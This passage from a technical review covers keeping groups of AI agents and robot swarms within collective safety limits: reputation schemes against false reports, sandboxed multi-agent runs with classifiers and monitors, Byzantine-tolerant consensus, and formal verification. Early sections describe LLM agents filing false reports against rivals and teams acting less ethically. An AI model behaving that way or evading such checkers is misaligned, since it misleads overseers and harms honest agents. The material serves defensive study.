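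Having a small language model check each report first helps, but an agent whose report is rejected can file another. Removing agents whose reports fail the check discourages this, but it also removes honest agents that make one mistake.

Ye and Steinhardt therefore give each agent a reputation that depends on its whole record. If v of its reports have proved valid and f have proved false, its reputation is

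(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, its reputation is added to the reported agent's suspicion score, and the checker investigates only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check. Reports from agents with poor records count for less, which also reduces the number of checks.

This version is too forgiving to an agent that mixes true and false reports. An agent with ten of each still has a reputation of 0.52. A more robust version, EscRepVote, makes each false report count for more than the one before by replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k is a penalty factor. With k at 3, the same agent's reputation is 0.07. An agent with no valid reports drops to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two. Triggering a check then takes four reports of that weight. A false report never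 removes the agent that filed it, so an agent that makes an honest mistake loses influence but stays in the group.

Ye and Steinhardt tested five schemes in twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. They scored each scheme on how well it removed violators while sparing the other agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

| Scheme | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
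| Remove anyone reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties (EscRepVote) | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote had the best worst-case result and came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. Removing false reporters worked best against agents that abused reporting heavily, but did worse than chance against the trained chatbots. So an operator who knows what kind of misconduct to expect might choose a different scheme. All the schemes except the first rely on the checker, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to mislead it.

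### A thousand agents behind one gateway

An operator can also make some violations impossible by controlling what the agents can access. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a November run in which 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, and no person directed them during the run.

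Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a virtual machine with no internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway, which passed requests to the language model, a shared store of code and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

In earlier tests, all the agents ran on one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Separate virtual machines solved this problem by in effect giving each agent a fixed share, so an agent that uses too much memory can exhaust only its own.

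The agents still had to share some things, so they used the database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Martin explains that the team chose this kind of database partly because its transactions can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. A transaction can check that a task is free and claim it in one step, so two agents that choose the same task don't both get it.

A single gateway is also well suited to enforcing a limit on the whole group. If the group may send at most 200 queries a minute, the gateway can count them all and hold back any over the limit, whatever the agents have agreed among themselves. The sandboxes can enforce the ban on internet access without counting anything, as long as every one is set up correctly.

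This arrangement controls what the agents can access but not what they conclude, so a mistaken note in the database can mislead hundreds of them at once. Mathematics is an easier test than most because a computer rejects any proof with an error. A team of agents that writes advertisements or negotiates contracts has no such check on its results.

### Rules, connections or smaller members

The experiments support different views about where the safety of a group should come from. The first is that it should come from the rules of the environment. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of specialised agents. For example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, so that together they could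 do what none of them can do alone. If the agents belong to different firms, no developer can test the whole network, and central supervision may be impossible.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose markets with built-in safeguards. Agents would have identities tied to legal owners, their actions would go into a permanent record, and circuit breakers would halt cascading failures. The market would reward compliance and tax harm to others. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on any agent's good intentions, and the Cournot results show that enforced consequences can work where a written ban fails.

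The proposal has a difficulty that Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. A market of agents is useful only if it affects the outside world, and every channel that lets it do so can also let harm out. People could approve the most serious actions, but they may be too slow or too easily persuaded. The proposal also relies on several layers of defence whose failures are largely unrelated. If four independent layers each miss one problem in ten, only one problem in 10,000 gets past them all. If a shared flaw makes all four fail together 1 per cent of the time, about one in 100 gets through. Layers that run on copies of the same model may well share such a flaw.

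The second view is that safety depends on who interacts with whom. The best evidence for it in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* is an experiment that kept the agents and their task the same and changed only the agents' order. Four agents with fixed roles, such as regulator and risk manager, worked one after another to assess 5,760 invented credit applications. With a small model, the share approved ranged from 67 to over 95 per cent depending on the order. With larger models it also varied, by 14 percentage points in one part of the paper and more than 21 in another. Testing each agent alone could not have revealed this effect.

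Letting the agents vote separately removed the effect of order. But when a small model then judged the votes, it approved about 98 per cent of all applicants, including 95 per cent of those with poor credit. A larger model in the same role approved 75 per cent of applicants with poor credit and 90 per cent of those with good credit. These results support the claim that structure matters, but weaken the paper's further claim that the choice of model doesn't decide the outcome. In Anthropic's experiments, too, identical arrangements led to very different outcomes with different models.

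Hyland and colleagues argued for a third view in June 2026, that groups of deliberately bounded agents are safer. The strongest reason, which also supports fixed shares, is that if the members' own limits are low enough, the group stays within its limit even when they all make the same choice. An agent with few tools and a short task is also easier to test thoroughly, and the operator can easily stop or replace it. The separate machines in the 1,000-agent run put part of this idea into practice.

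The weakness is that small abilities can combine, as the proof about combined capabilities showed, so the operator also has to bound the links between agents. In Tomašev and colleagues' network of specialists, each agent is bounded but the group as a whole is not. Good conduct by each agent may not carry over to the group either. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues found that teams of agents produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

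These views can be combined, but they differ on what an operator should change first, and the existing results only partly settle that. On the shared token budget, structure and model mattered about equally. Replacing the single agent with a talking team lowered performance by 34 percentage points with Opus 5 and 20 with Sonnet 5, while replacing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 lowered it by 32 points for the single agent and 18 for the team. In the Cournot market, the rules mattered more than the model. With no rule, the average score differed by at most 0.8 between models and pairings, while enforcement lowered it by 1.3.

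Neither study varied all the relevant factors at once. A better test would give many groups the same task and the same collective limit, then independently vary the penalties, the pattern of communication, each member's abilities and the underlying model. It would count both violations and finished work, because a group can avoid violations by doing nothing.

If the market view is right, penalties should reduce violations under every pattern of communication, including with models the designers never tested. If connections matter most, rearranging them should change the number of violations more than replacing the model or adding penalties. If bounded agents are safer, groups of them should break the limit less often than groups of more capable agents doing the same amount of work, even when the bounded agents could combine their abilities. Tests would have to include large groups, because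 a design that works with ten agents may fail at 100, as the single shared machine did.

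## Lost, faulty and dishonest members

If each of 1,000 robots has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing during a mission, at least one fails in about 63 per cent of missions (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With ten robots, the figure is 1 per cent. A large group therefore usually works with some members broken, and its collective limit must still hold. With 1,000 robots, four or fewer fail in 99.6 per cent of missions, so a designer could require the limit to hold with any four broken.

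The designer also has to define "broken". A failed robot may stop completely, keep doing part of its job, lose contact or send false reports, and each failure affects the group differently.

### Dead robots and half-dead ones

Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined six kinds of fault in a swarm of wheeled robots that stays together by radio and moves to surround a beacon. They judged how each fault would affect five swarm behaviours, such as keeping together and avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six a serious one. In all six serious cases, a robot could no longer drive but was still in contact with the others. Its neighbours treat it as part of the group and turn back when they start to lose contact with it, so it keeps them from moving away. A total loss of power was the least serious fault, because the others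 drive around the dead robot.

That ranking reflects each failure's effect on the swarm's task, and a safety limit can change it. A dead robot in a fire lane still blocks the lane. Winfield and Nembrini class a broken radio as a minor problem, but a robot with one could wander into a packing area without being counted.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the anchoring effect with ten small robots that used infrared light instead of radio. Each robot avoided close neighbours. After 2.5 seconds without having to avoid one, it turned towards the centre of the group, which it estimated from the other robots' flashes. Robots that could see the beacon kept slightly farther from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The group needed at least five robots to do this, because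 one robot's sensor could not tell where the beacon was.

The researchers then disabled one or two robots and timed how long the others took to get clear of them, with ten runs for each fault.

| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot without power | 387 s |
| Two robots without power | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors, still flashing | 879 s |
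| Two robots with dead motors, still flashing | 1,279 s, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One robot without power delayed the group by about a minute, and one with failed motors delayed it by about nine. Times varied widely between runs, and some working robots stayed behind with the broken ones. A simple remedy may be for a robot to switch off its own signal when it detects that its wheels are not responding, which would turn the worse fault into the milder one.

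### Why a larger swarm can be less reliable

Both papers reject the formula 1 − pᴺ for a swarm's reliability because a swarm needs more than one working robot. The formula assumes that each of the N robots fails with probability p and that the swarm works as long as one robot does. Under those assumptions, adding spare robots would make even a small swarm almost certain to work.

Bjerknes and Winfield instead require at least k of the N robots to work. They assume that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a figure from a study of 13 robots made by other manufacturers. If a swarm of ten needs at least five working robots, it has a 99.5 per cent chance of still having them after 100 minutes, but only a 29 per cent chance after eight hours.

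This model still favours larger swarms, but it leaves out the time needed to escape a half-dead robot. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has farther to go before its last member is clear. By their estimate, escape takes 87.9 seconds for each robot in the swarm, and more robots can fail in the meantime. They also assume that the swarm gets away only if at least 90 per cent of its robots are working. Their formula then gives these results:

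| Robots | Time to escape | Average failures in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 80 | 117 min | 17.3 | 8 | 0.5% |

If robots ran for 24 hours between failures, the largest swarm with 90 per cent reliability would grow from about 20 robots to 70. The exact numbers are uncertain because they are extrapolated from results with ten robots and based on the worst kind of fault. But the reasoning applies to any group in which failures accumulate faster than the group can recover. Bjerknes and Winfield conclude that large swarms need an active way to deal with failed members, which they compare to an immune response.

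### Old and missing reports

A healthy member can also cause a limit to be broken if the others have old information about it. Suppose a robot's top speed is v and its last report is A seconds old. It is now at most vA from the position it reported. A neighbour that must stay at least D away can therefore do so by keeping at least D + vA from the reported position.

To find the largest A, suppose robots report ten times a second and each report takes up to 0.05 seconds to arrive. If no reports are lost, the latest one is never more than 0.15 seconds old. If five in a row are lost, it can be 0.65 seconds old. For robots with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, a minimum distance of 0.5 m and a gain of 1, the margin affects how fast they may approach each other:

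| Reports lost in a row | Oldest report | Extra distance | Highest closing speed at 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, instant information | 0 s | 0 | 0.375 m/s |
| None | 0.15 s | 7.5 cm | 0.33 m/s |
| Five | 0.65 s | 32.5 cm | 0.16 m/s |

No margin covers every possible gap between reports. If one report in ten is lost at random, six in a row will go missing about once every four working days for each neighbour. Real losses often come in bunches, for example when a robot drives behind a metal rack, so long gaps will be more common. The robot therefore also needs a rule for when the margin runs out, such as stopping if a nearby robot's last report is more than 0.65 seconds old. If the other robot has also lost contact, it stops too. Robots that cannot stop at once need their braking distance added to the margin.

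The same reasoning works for counts and totals. If the limit is a maximum, the coordinator should count a missing member as present as soon as it could have arrived. If a robot was 10 m from the packing area when it last reported and can travel at 0.5 m/s, the coordinator has to count it as inside the area after 20 seconds. The robot's share of the charging circuit stays reserved until its lease runs out. If the limit is a minimum, such as five patrol robots on watch, the coordinator has to count a missing member as absent.

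### One false report

A Byzantine member may behave or report arbitrarily, either because of a fault or on purpose. A sensor stuck at zero has the same effect as a hacked robot that always reports zero, so one defence can cover both.

Suppose ten robots each measure the load on a 30 kW circuit. The true load is 28 kW, but one robot reports 0. The average of the ten reports is 25.2 kW, so 4.8 kW appears to be free. If the robots use all of it for charging, the load rises to 32.8 kW. They could instead rely on the highest reported load. This prevents the overload, but then a single false report of 30 kW stops all charging.

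A better method is to discard the F highest and F lowest reports and average the rest, where F is the largest number of false reports the designer expects. With F at 1, this removes the false 0 and gives an average of about 28 kW. If at most F reports are false, every remaining report lies within the range of the honest ones, because any false report above or below that range would be discarded. A false report can still shift the average within that range, so the method works best when honest readings are close together. The method also depends on F being large enough. If two robots falsely report 0 and F is 1, one false report remains and the average falls to 24.5 kW.

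### How well connected the network must be

In a swarm, a robot usually receives values only from its neighbours. It can apply the same filter to those values, average the rest with its own, and repeat until the group agrees. But the filter also discards values from honest robots, which can stop the group from agreeing.

*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network in which this happens. A version with eight robots has two groups of four. Each robot is linked to the other three in its group and to one partner in the other group. Suppose F is 1, the first group starts with the value 10 and the second starts with 20. Each robot in the first group receives 10, 10, 10 and 20. It discards the 20 as the highest value and one 10 as the lowest, and stays at 10. The second group stays at 20 for the same reason,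 so the two groups never agree, even though no robot sends a false value.

This network is well connected by the usual measures, since splitting it requires the loss of four robots and λ₂ is 2, but its r-robustness is low. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate sets of members, at least one set contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own set. This network is only 1-robust because every robot has just one neighbour outside its group. The filter guarantees that the honest members will reach agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest member has more than F liars among its neighbours. To tolerate one liar, this guarantee requires a 3-robust network.

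Five robots in a line, 2 m apart with a radio range of 6 m, meet this condition. Every pair has a link except the two at the ends. Of any two separate sets of these robots, one has at most two members, and at least one of those members has three or more neighbours outside its set. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives the general rule that 4F + 1 robots in a connected formation with spacing ℓ are (2F + 1)-robust if their range is at least 3Fℓ. The five robots are the smallest case (F = 1). Tolerating two dishonest robots (F = 2) takes nine robots and a range of 12 m at the same spacing.

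Larger groups need a less demanding pattern of links. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) assigns each point on the floor to the nearest robot and links robots whose regions touch. It proves that this network can tolerate one uncooperative robot. Adding links to more distant neighbours improves this tolerance.

Checking an arbitrary network for robustness is hard. With 20 robots, a check has to compare about 1.7 billion pairs of sets, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method stays fast for every large network. They also prove that in large random networks, robustness appears at about the same density of links as ordinary connectivity. The eight-robot network is therefore mathematically unusual, but robots working in two rooms joined by a doorway could easily form something like it.

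The guarantee also assumes that the same members stay bad. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (2020) shows that the standard filter can fail when the fault moves from one member to another, as a computer virus might, even if the number of bad members at any one time stays within the limit.

### Paying to report

Filters also fail if one robot can pretend to be many. In *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020), robots pay for each report they submit. A blockchain is a record that every member keeps a copy of. Members add to it by an agreed procedure that makes old entries very hard to change. A program stored in the record, called a smart contract, collects the reports and pays the robots.

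The study simulated 20 robots that had to estimate how much of a floor was white, when the true figure was 75 per cent. Up to seven of the robots were dishonest and always reported zero. With plain averaging, a single dishonest robot typically shifted the honest robots' estimates by more than ten percentage points. A filter with F set to 2 tolerated up to three. In runs of fixed length, even seven had little effect on the blockchain method, but when the swarm decided when to stop, the average error with seven was about 20 percentage points. A single robot that created a new identity every second defeated both averaging methods. It could not flood the blockchain with reports, because each one required a deposit of 40 tokens.

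The comparison puts the filter at a disadvantage. Robots were within range of only 2.4 others on average, while the 5-robust network needed for F = 2 gives every member at least five neighbours. Robots collected messages for 45 seconds at a time, which helped. The main error figure also came from one robot picked at random, which was sometimes a liar. A liar keeps its own false estimate under the averaging methods, but with a blockchain it holds the same record as everyone else.

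Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) moved the method to real robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. Every robot receives small amounts of tokens, less and less often over time. The contract accepts reports within 20 percentage points of the current estimate, refunds their deposits and divides the deposits from rejected reports among them. If 13 of 16 reports pass, the three rejected robots lose 120 tokens in total and the others gain about nine each. Liars soon run out of tokens and can seldom report.

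The median error stayed below 2.2 points in tests with 24 real robots, up to nine of them liars, and below 3 points in simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them liars. The swarm took longer to settle on an estimate when it contained more liars, and the method fails once more than half the robots are bad. The software used about 26 per cent of each robot's processor time and up to 16 per cent of its memory. After ten hours, the record for 120 robots took up 73.6 MB.

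Honest robots can also lose out. In one run, two of the 18 honest robots happened to send poor estimates early, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned far less than the others for the rest of the run. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) uses tokens as reputation, so they also determine how much a robot's later reports count. This helps the swarm recover from past attacks, but a robot with bad luck at the start would also have less influence.

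A blockchain is too slow to prevent collisions. It adds entries at least 15 seconds apart, and a robot moving at 0.5 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving time-critical decisions to the individual robots. A blockchain could still track which robots belong to the group or how much power each may use.

### Faults that members share

Every defence so far assumes that most members are right. But a fault in a shared design, map, positioning signal or software update can make many members fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. This can happen even in a swarm with no leader, although Winfield and Nembrini say swarms are robust partly because nothing in them is central, so they have no common point of failure.

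Suppose at least five patrol robots must stay on watch, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing during a shift. The last column adds a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update stops all of them.

| Robots sent out | At least five working, independent failures only | With the shared fault as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.4% | 76.6% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| 8 | 99.96% | 98.96% |
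| 12 | Over 99.9999% | 99.0% |

The first two spare robots help a great deal, but any more add little because no number of them can raise the figure above 99 per cent.

A fault shared by most members can also make a filter discard the correct readings. If an update makes 18 of 20 robots read the circuit's load 10 per cent too low, they report 25.2 kW. The two robots without the update correctly report 28 kW, and a filter with F set to 2 discards both readings as outliers.

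Differences between members help reveal faults. An operator can update two robots at a time and compare their readings with those of the rest, or use two makes of sensor. The operator can also check the group's estimate against the meter at the breaker.

### Removing suspects

A group may need to remove a bad member, because ignoring its reports does not stop it from blocking an aisle or drawing power. The group first has to identify the right one. Shefi et al. point out that a robot judges its neighbours' speed from its own, which it often measures badly. It may therefore blame a neighbour for its own error. According to *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), real faults may build up slowly, like dirt on a motor, but most earlier work tested detectors on sudden ones. That paper aims to predict failures so that robots can act before they happen.

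Even a good detector can remove more honest members than bad ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 robots are bad, and a check catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It flags nine or ten bad robots and about 20 honest ones. If the group repeats the check every eight minutes and mistakes are independent, an honest robot has a 70 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in eight hours.

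Voting can make a group less likely to reject an honest robot by mistake. If 11 robots judge an honest robot independently and each has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a majority votes against it about three times in 100 million. But if they all apply the same rule to the same reports, they make the same mistakes, and the chance is 2 per cent again.

*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests voting in swarms that new robots can join. A fixed threshold was not enough to stop dishonest robots. When the smart contract accepted reports within 10 points of the current estimate, robots that reported 9 points below it passed every time and dragged the estimate down. In the proposed system, each robot therefore keeps its detection method private. About every eight minutes, all the robots, including bad ones that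 name honest robots, submit lists of suspects, and any robot on at least half the lists has to leave.

The result depended heavily on when newcomers could vote. In one simulated test, bad robots kept joining a healthy swarm of 12, two for each robot removed. If newcomers could vote after sending one valid report, they voted out the honest robots and their share of the swarm reached 100 per cent. If they had to send ten valid reports first, their share peaked at 80 per cent but fell below a third once new robots stopped arriving.

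The swarm also removed honest robots, and it removed more of them when the liars were subtle or newcomers could vote early. One cause was that the detection rule treats near-identical reports as a sign of collusion, but honest robots' reports also become nearly identical as they converge on the right answer. Losing too many honest robots can also stall the blockchain, which needs a majority of its authorised members to keep adding entries. The group then cannot remove anyone. Language-model agents that file false reports against their rivals create a similar problem, and giving members with a poor record less influence helped there too.

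How readily a group should remove suspected members depends on whether its safety limit is a maximum or a minimum. Under a maximum, the group loses only a robot's work if it removes an honest one by mistake. Under a minimum, each mistaken removal brings the group closer to a breach, so it should have a replacement in place before it removes a suspect. A robot that has been voted out can still draw power, so the coordinator has to keep counting its maximum possible draw until someone has cut its power or towed it away.

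## Showing that the limit holds before deployment

A group can stay within its limit for months only because it has not yet met a situation that would make it break the limit. Before deployment, an operator can gather four kinds of evidence that the group will stay within the limit.

| Evidence | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for any group size | Every run of every group, in a model | Whether real robots behave like the model |
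| Exhaustive check of one size | Every run of that group, in a model | Other sizes, and the model |
| Repeated simulation | A sample of runs | Rare events, other sizes, and the simulator |
| Trials with real robots | A few runs | Almost every other run |

The table ranks each kind of evidence from strongest to weakest by how much of the group's possible behaviour it covers. But only the trials use real hardware, such as wheels and radios, so a proof does not replace them.

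### A proof for any number of members

The entry permits described earlier give a simple example. A coordinator has five permits for the packing area, and a robot returns its permit only once its whole body is outside. Let f be the number of free permits and r the number that robots hold. At the start, f is 5 and r is 0. Issuing a permit lowers f by one and raises r by one, and returning it does the reverse. No other step changes either number, so f + r is always 5. Since f can't be negative, r is never more than 5. Only robots that hold permits can be inside, so there are never more than five in the area.

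An invariant is a statement that stays true at every step, like f + r = 5. The proof works for any number of robots, as long as every robot obeys the permit rule.

Some proofs also allow for dishonest members. *Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) analyses a vote among n members, of which at most t are dishonest (Byzantine). A member accepts an answer only after counting at least n − t votes for it, and n must be greater than 3t.

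Suppose ten robots vote on whether a gate is open, up to three are dishonest, and accepting an answer takes seven votes. The dishonest robots can tell some members "open" and others "closed", so an answer may need only four honest votes. Two honest robots could accept opposite answers only if there were eight honest votes, four for each answer, but there are at least seven honest robots and every dishonest robot fewer than three raises the number of honest votes each answer needs. With nine robots and a threshold of six votes, each answer may need only three honest votes, so six honest robots can split evenly and accept opposite answers. In general, if at most t of n robots are dishonest and acceptance takes n − t votes, the same arithmetic rules out a split whenever n is greater than 3t.

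Real protocols chain many such steps together, and proofs by hand soon become unreliable. With Eichler and Jacobs's method, an engineer can verify one module at a time and then replace it with a single step that all members take together. Their program checks that the replacement is faithful to the original.

### Checking every state of a small group

A model checker is a program that explores every joint state a modelled group can reach. If a sequence of steps breaks the limit, the program returns it as a counterexample. Ordinary testing tries only some sequences, so it can miss one that breaks the limit.

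Each extra robot multiplies the number of joint states, so 20 robots with 10 states each have 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion of these a second would need about 3,200 years. If the robots are identical and the limit depends only on how many are in each state, the checker can store just those counts. There are about 10 million ways to distribute 20 identical robots among 10 states, and the same computer could check them all in a fraction of a second.

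Counting helps less when positions matter. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked a simple rule for keeping a swarm together. A robot drives forward until it has too few neighbours in radio range, then turns round. Once it is back in contact, it turns left or right at random and carries on. The rule had to ensure that a robot that lost contact would always regain it eventually.

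The robots move on a grid of 5 by 5 squares whose opposite edges join. With four directions and two modes of movement, each robot has 200 states, so two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. The check passed within a second for two robots moving in step, but it failed for three. In the counterexample, two robots drive north together while the third drives south, loses contact and turns round. It then follows the others forever at the same speed, two rows behind. The pair never waits, because each of them still has a neighbour.

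Doubling the radio range did not fix this, nor did requiring two neighbours instead of one. The rule's inventor already knew of the flaw, and simulations with the same settings reproduced it.

Other failures came from the model. When the robots moved at independent rates, even two robots failed, because the checker let one take hundreds of steps before the other reacted. Real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their links several times per step, so Dixon and colleagues judged it more realistic to model them as moving in step. An engineer has to check whether each counterexample comes from an unrealistic model, and has to examine passes just as carefully, since such a model can also hide a real failure.

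Dixon and colleagues point out that the requirement would be too weak for larger groups. Four robots could split into two pairs that drift apart permanently, and every robot would still have a neighbour.

### When a small group can stand in for every larger one

No program can determine, for every robot design and every limit, whether the limit holds at all group sizes. Apt and Kozen proved this in 1986, and it remains true even when each member is a machine with finitely many states, as *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024) explains.

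No general method can decide whether a limit holds for every group size, because a group can act as a computer. Suppose each robot stores one cell of the computer's memory, so that a larger group can run a program for longer before it runs out of memory. Suppose also that the limit is that the program must never finish. Deciding whether this limit holds for every group size would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, and Turing proved that no general method can do that.

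The result rules out one method for all designs, but many particular designs are still provable, like the permit rule. For some, there is a cut-off, a group size whose result also settles every larger size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, search for one in two stages:

1. They model one robot exactly and replace all the others with a list of the states that at least one of them occupies. This model stays the same size however many robots it represents. If the limit holds in it, the limit holds for every group.
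2. If the limit fails there, the result is inconclusive, because the simplified model also allows some behaviour that no real group could produce. The program then looks for a group size that can reproduce everything relevant in the simplified model. That size is a cut-off.

They applied this to the rule that Dixon and colleagues had checked. The search took about nine minutes and found a cut-off of three robots. Checking three robots took 15 seconds and showed that the rule fails, which, given the cut-off, means it fails for every larger swarm too. Without the cut-off, checking larger swarms would soon have taken too long. Five robots took 197 seconds, and seven exceeded the time allowed.

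The proof covers any number of robots, but only on a floor of 5 by 5 squares. The model also has no collision avoidance, and all the robots start in the same square. The result for 1,000 robots therefore describes a 25-square floor where robots can occupy the same square, unlike a real warehouse.

The search may also never end, because some systems have no cut-off. Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove this in *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, using a system in which each trip by one member permanently uses up another. A comparable case would be a group of robots in which one can cross a ditch only if another lies down in it for good, and each crossing needs a new robot. The limit "no robot crosses more than ten times" holds for 11 robots and fails for 12. A limit of 100 crossings first fails at 102 robots, so no single test size settles every limit of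 this kind.

Researchers have since extended these checks to more designs. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems*, give cut-off procedures for three classes of system, which differ in how the members interact. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, extend the approach to groups of any size whose agents combine neural networks with explicit rules. An operator whose design fits one of these classes can get a result that holds for every group size. Otherwise, it may be easier to change the design, for example by adding permits, than to find a proof for the existing one.

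### Building the controllers from the limit

An engineer can have a program construct a controller that meets the limit, instead of checking a finished one. *Verifiable Control of Robotic Swarm from High-level Specifications* (Chen, Moarref and Kress-Gazit, 2018) starts from requirements in temporal logic. In one example, the swarm must repeatedly occupy regions A and B at the same time, every robot must repeatedly visit region C, and no robot may be in C while another is in A or B.

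The program first finds a plan for the whole swarm, then splits it between two groups of robots. It also adds points where the groups must wait for each other. After leaving A and B, both groups wait in region D until every robot is out before going on to C. A slow group therefore delays the task without breaking the limit. While the robots move, a safety filter keeps them apart and treats the borders of forbidden regions as walls.

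Chen and colleagues ran such controllers on groups of 12, 9 and 7 real robots. They tested the group of nine once with a central filter and once with a filter for each robot. With the central filter, one robot stopped responding after 122 seconds, probably because of a network delay or slipping wheels, and others collided. With separate filters, a robot also failed, but its failure caused no such collisions. One run of each is too few to establish which filter is safer, but the run with the central filter shows that a controller with a correct plan can still fail when a robot doesn't carry out its commands. The method also can't guarantee that the robots won't deadlock, which could stop them from making their required visits.

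A more ambitious program would look for the best possible controllers, given that each robot sees only part of the situation. Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2002 that, for two or more agents with different partial views, deciding whether any joint plan reaches a given level of performance within a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. NEXP-complete problems provably have no solution method that stays fast as they grow.

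For example, suppose two robots each choose between two actions at every step and receive one of two signals between steps. A full plan specifies an action for every possible history of signals. Over five steps there are 31 histories, so each robot has 2³¹ plans and the pair has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ joint plans. A sixth step raises the number of joint plans to about 8.5 × 10³⁷.

This result is about finding the best plan in the worst case. It doesn't prevent an engineer from finding a good plan or checking a simple one that already exists. If the robots can share everything they see instantly and without penalty, the problem reduces to that of a single planner, which is easier. Fixed shares and permits avoid the search but give up some performance.

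### How many clean runs are enough

When a design is too complicated for a proof, the operator can simulate it many times and count the breaches. Suppose 300 independent runs produce none. If the true breach rate were 1 per cent per run, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The operator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n clean runs give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

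| Breach rate to rule out, per run | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If each simulated run takes a minute of computing, three million runs take 5.7 years on one processor and about two days on a thousand. Real robots could not complete that many runs.

The meaning of any probabilistic limit depends on the period it covers. If a run lasts 200 seconds, an eight-hour shift is as long as 144 runs, so a 1 per cent chance of a breach per run means a 76 per cent chance of at least one breach per shift.

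The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one run 300 times with the same random numbers provides no more evidence than running it once. Simulating only quiet hours doesn't test whether the limit holds during busy ones.

It also assumes that the team doesn't keep testing until it passes. Suppose the true breach rate is 1 per cent, and the team makes ten changes that have no effect on it, testing each version with 300 new runs. The chance that at least one version passes is about 40 per cent. The team should fix the number of runs in advance and record every failed version. If it decides beforehand to tolerate one breach, it needs about 473 runs to support the same 1 per cent limit.

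### From 20 robots to 200

Clean runs with 20 robots support a safety claim only for groups of that size. At 1 kW each, 20 robots can't overload the 30 kW circuit, even in three million runs, but 200 robots could.

Other breaches can happen in the small group but are much more likely in the large one. Suppose the test with 20 robots has ruled out breach rates above 1 per cent per run, but no lower. The table shows how high the rate could be with 200 robots on the same floor, if every possible combination of robots has the same independent chance of causing a breach.

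| What causes a breach | Combinations among 20 | Combinations among 200 | Possible breach rate with 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| Two robots | 190 | 19,900 | 65% |
| Three robots | 1,140 | 1,313,400 | Over 99.99% |

If the floor also grows tenfold, which keeps the density constant, the rate for pairs rises only to about 10 per cent.

To claim that a limit holds for 200 robots, the operator needs either runs with 200 or an argument that extends what was shown for fewer robots to 200. An invariant or a cut-off can provide that argument. So can a sum of worst cases: if each of the 200 robots is held to a fixed share of 0.15 kW, the group can draw at most 30 kW. Tests at 20, 50, 100 and 200 robots can show where performance starts to worsen, but the results at 100 don't guarantee those at 200, because jams can appear suddenly above a certain density.

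### Four kinds of evidence about one fire exit

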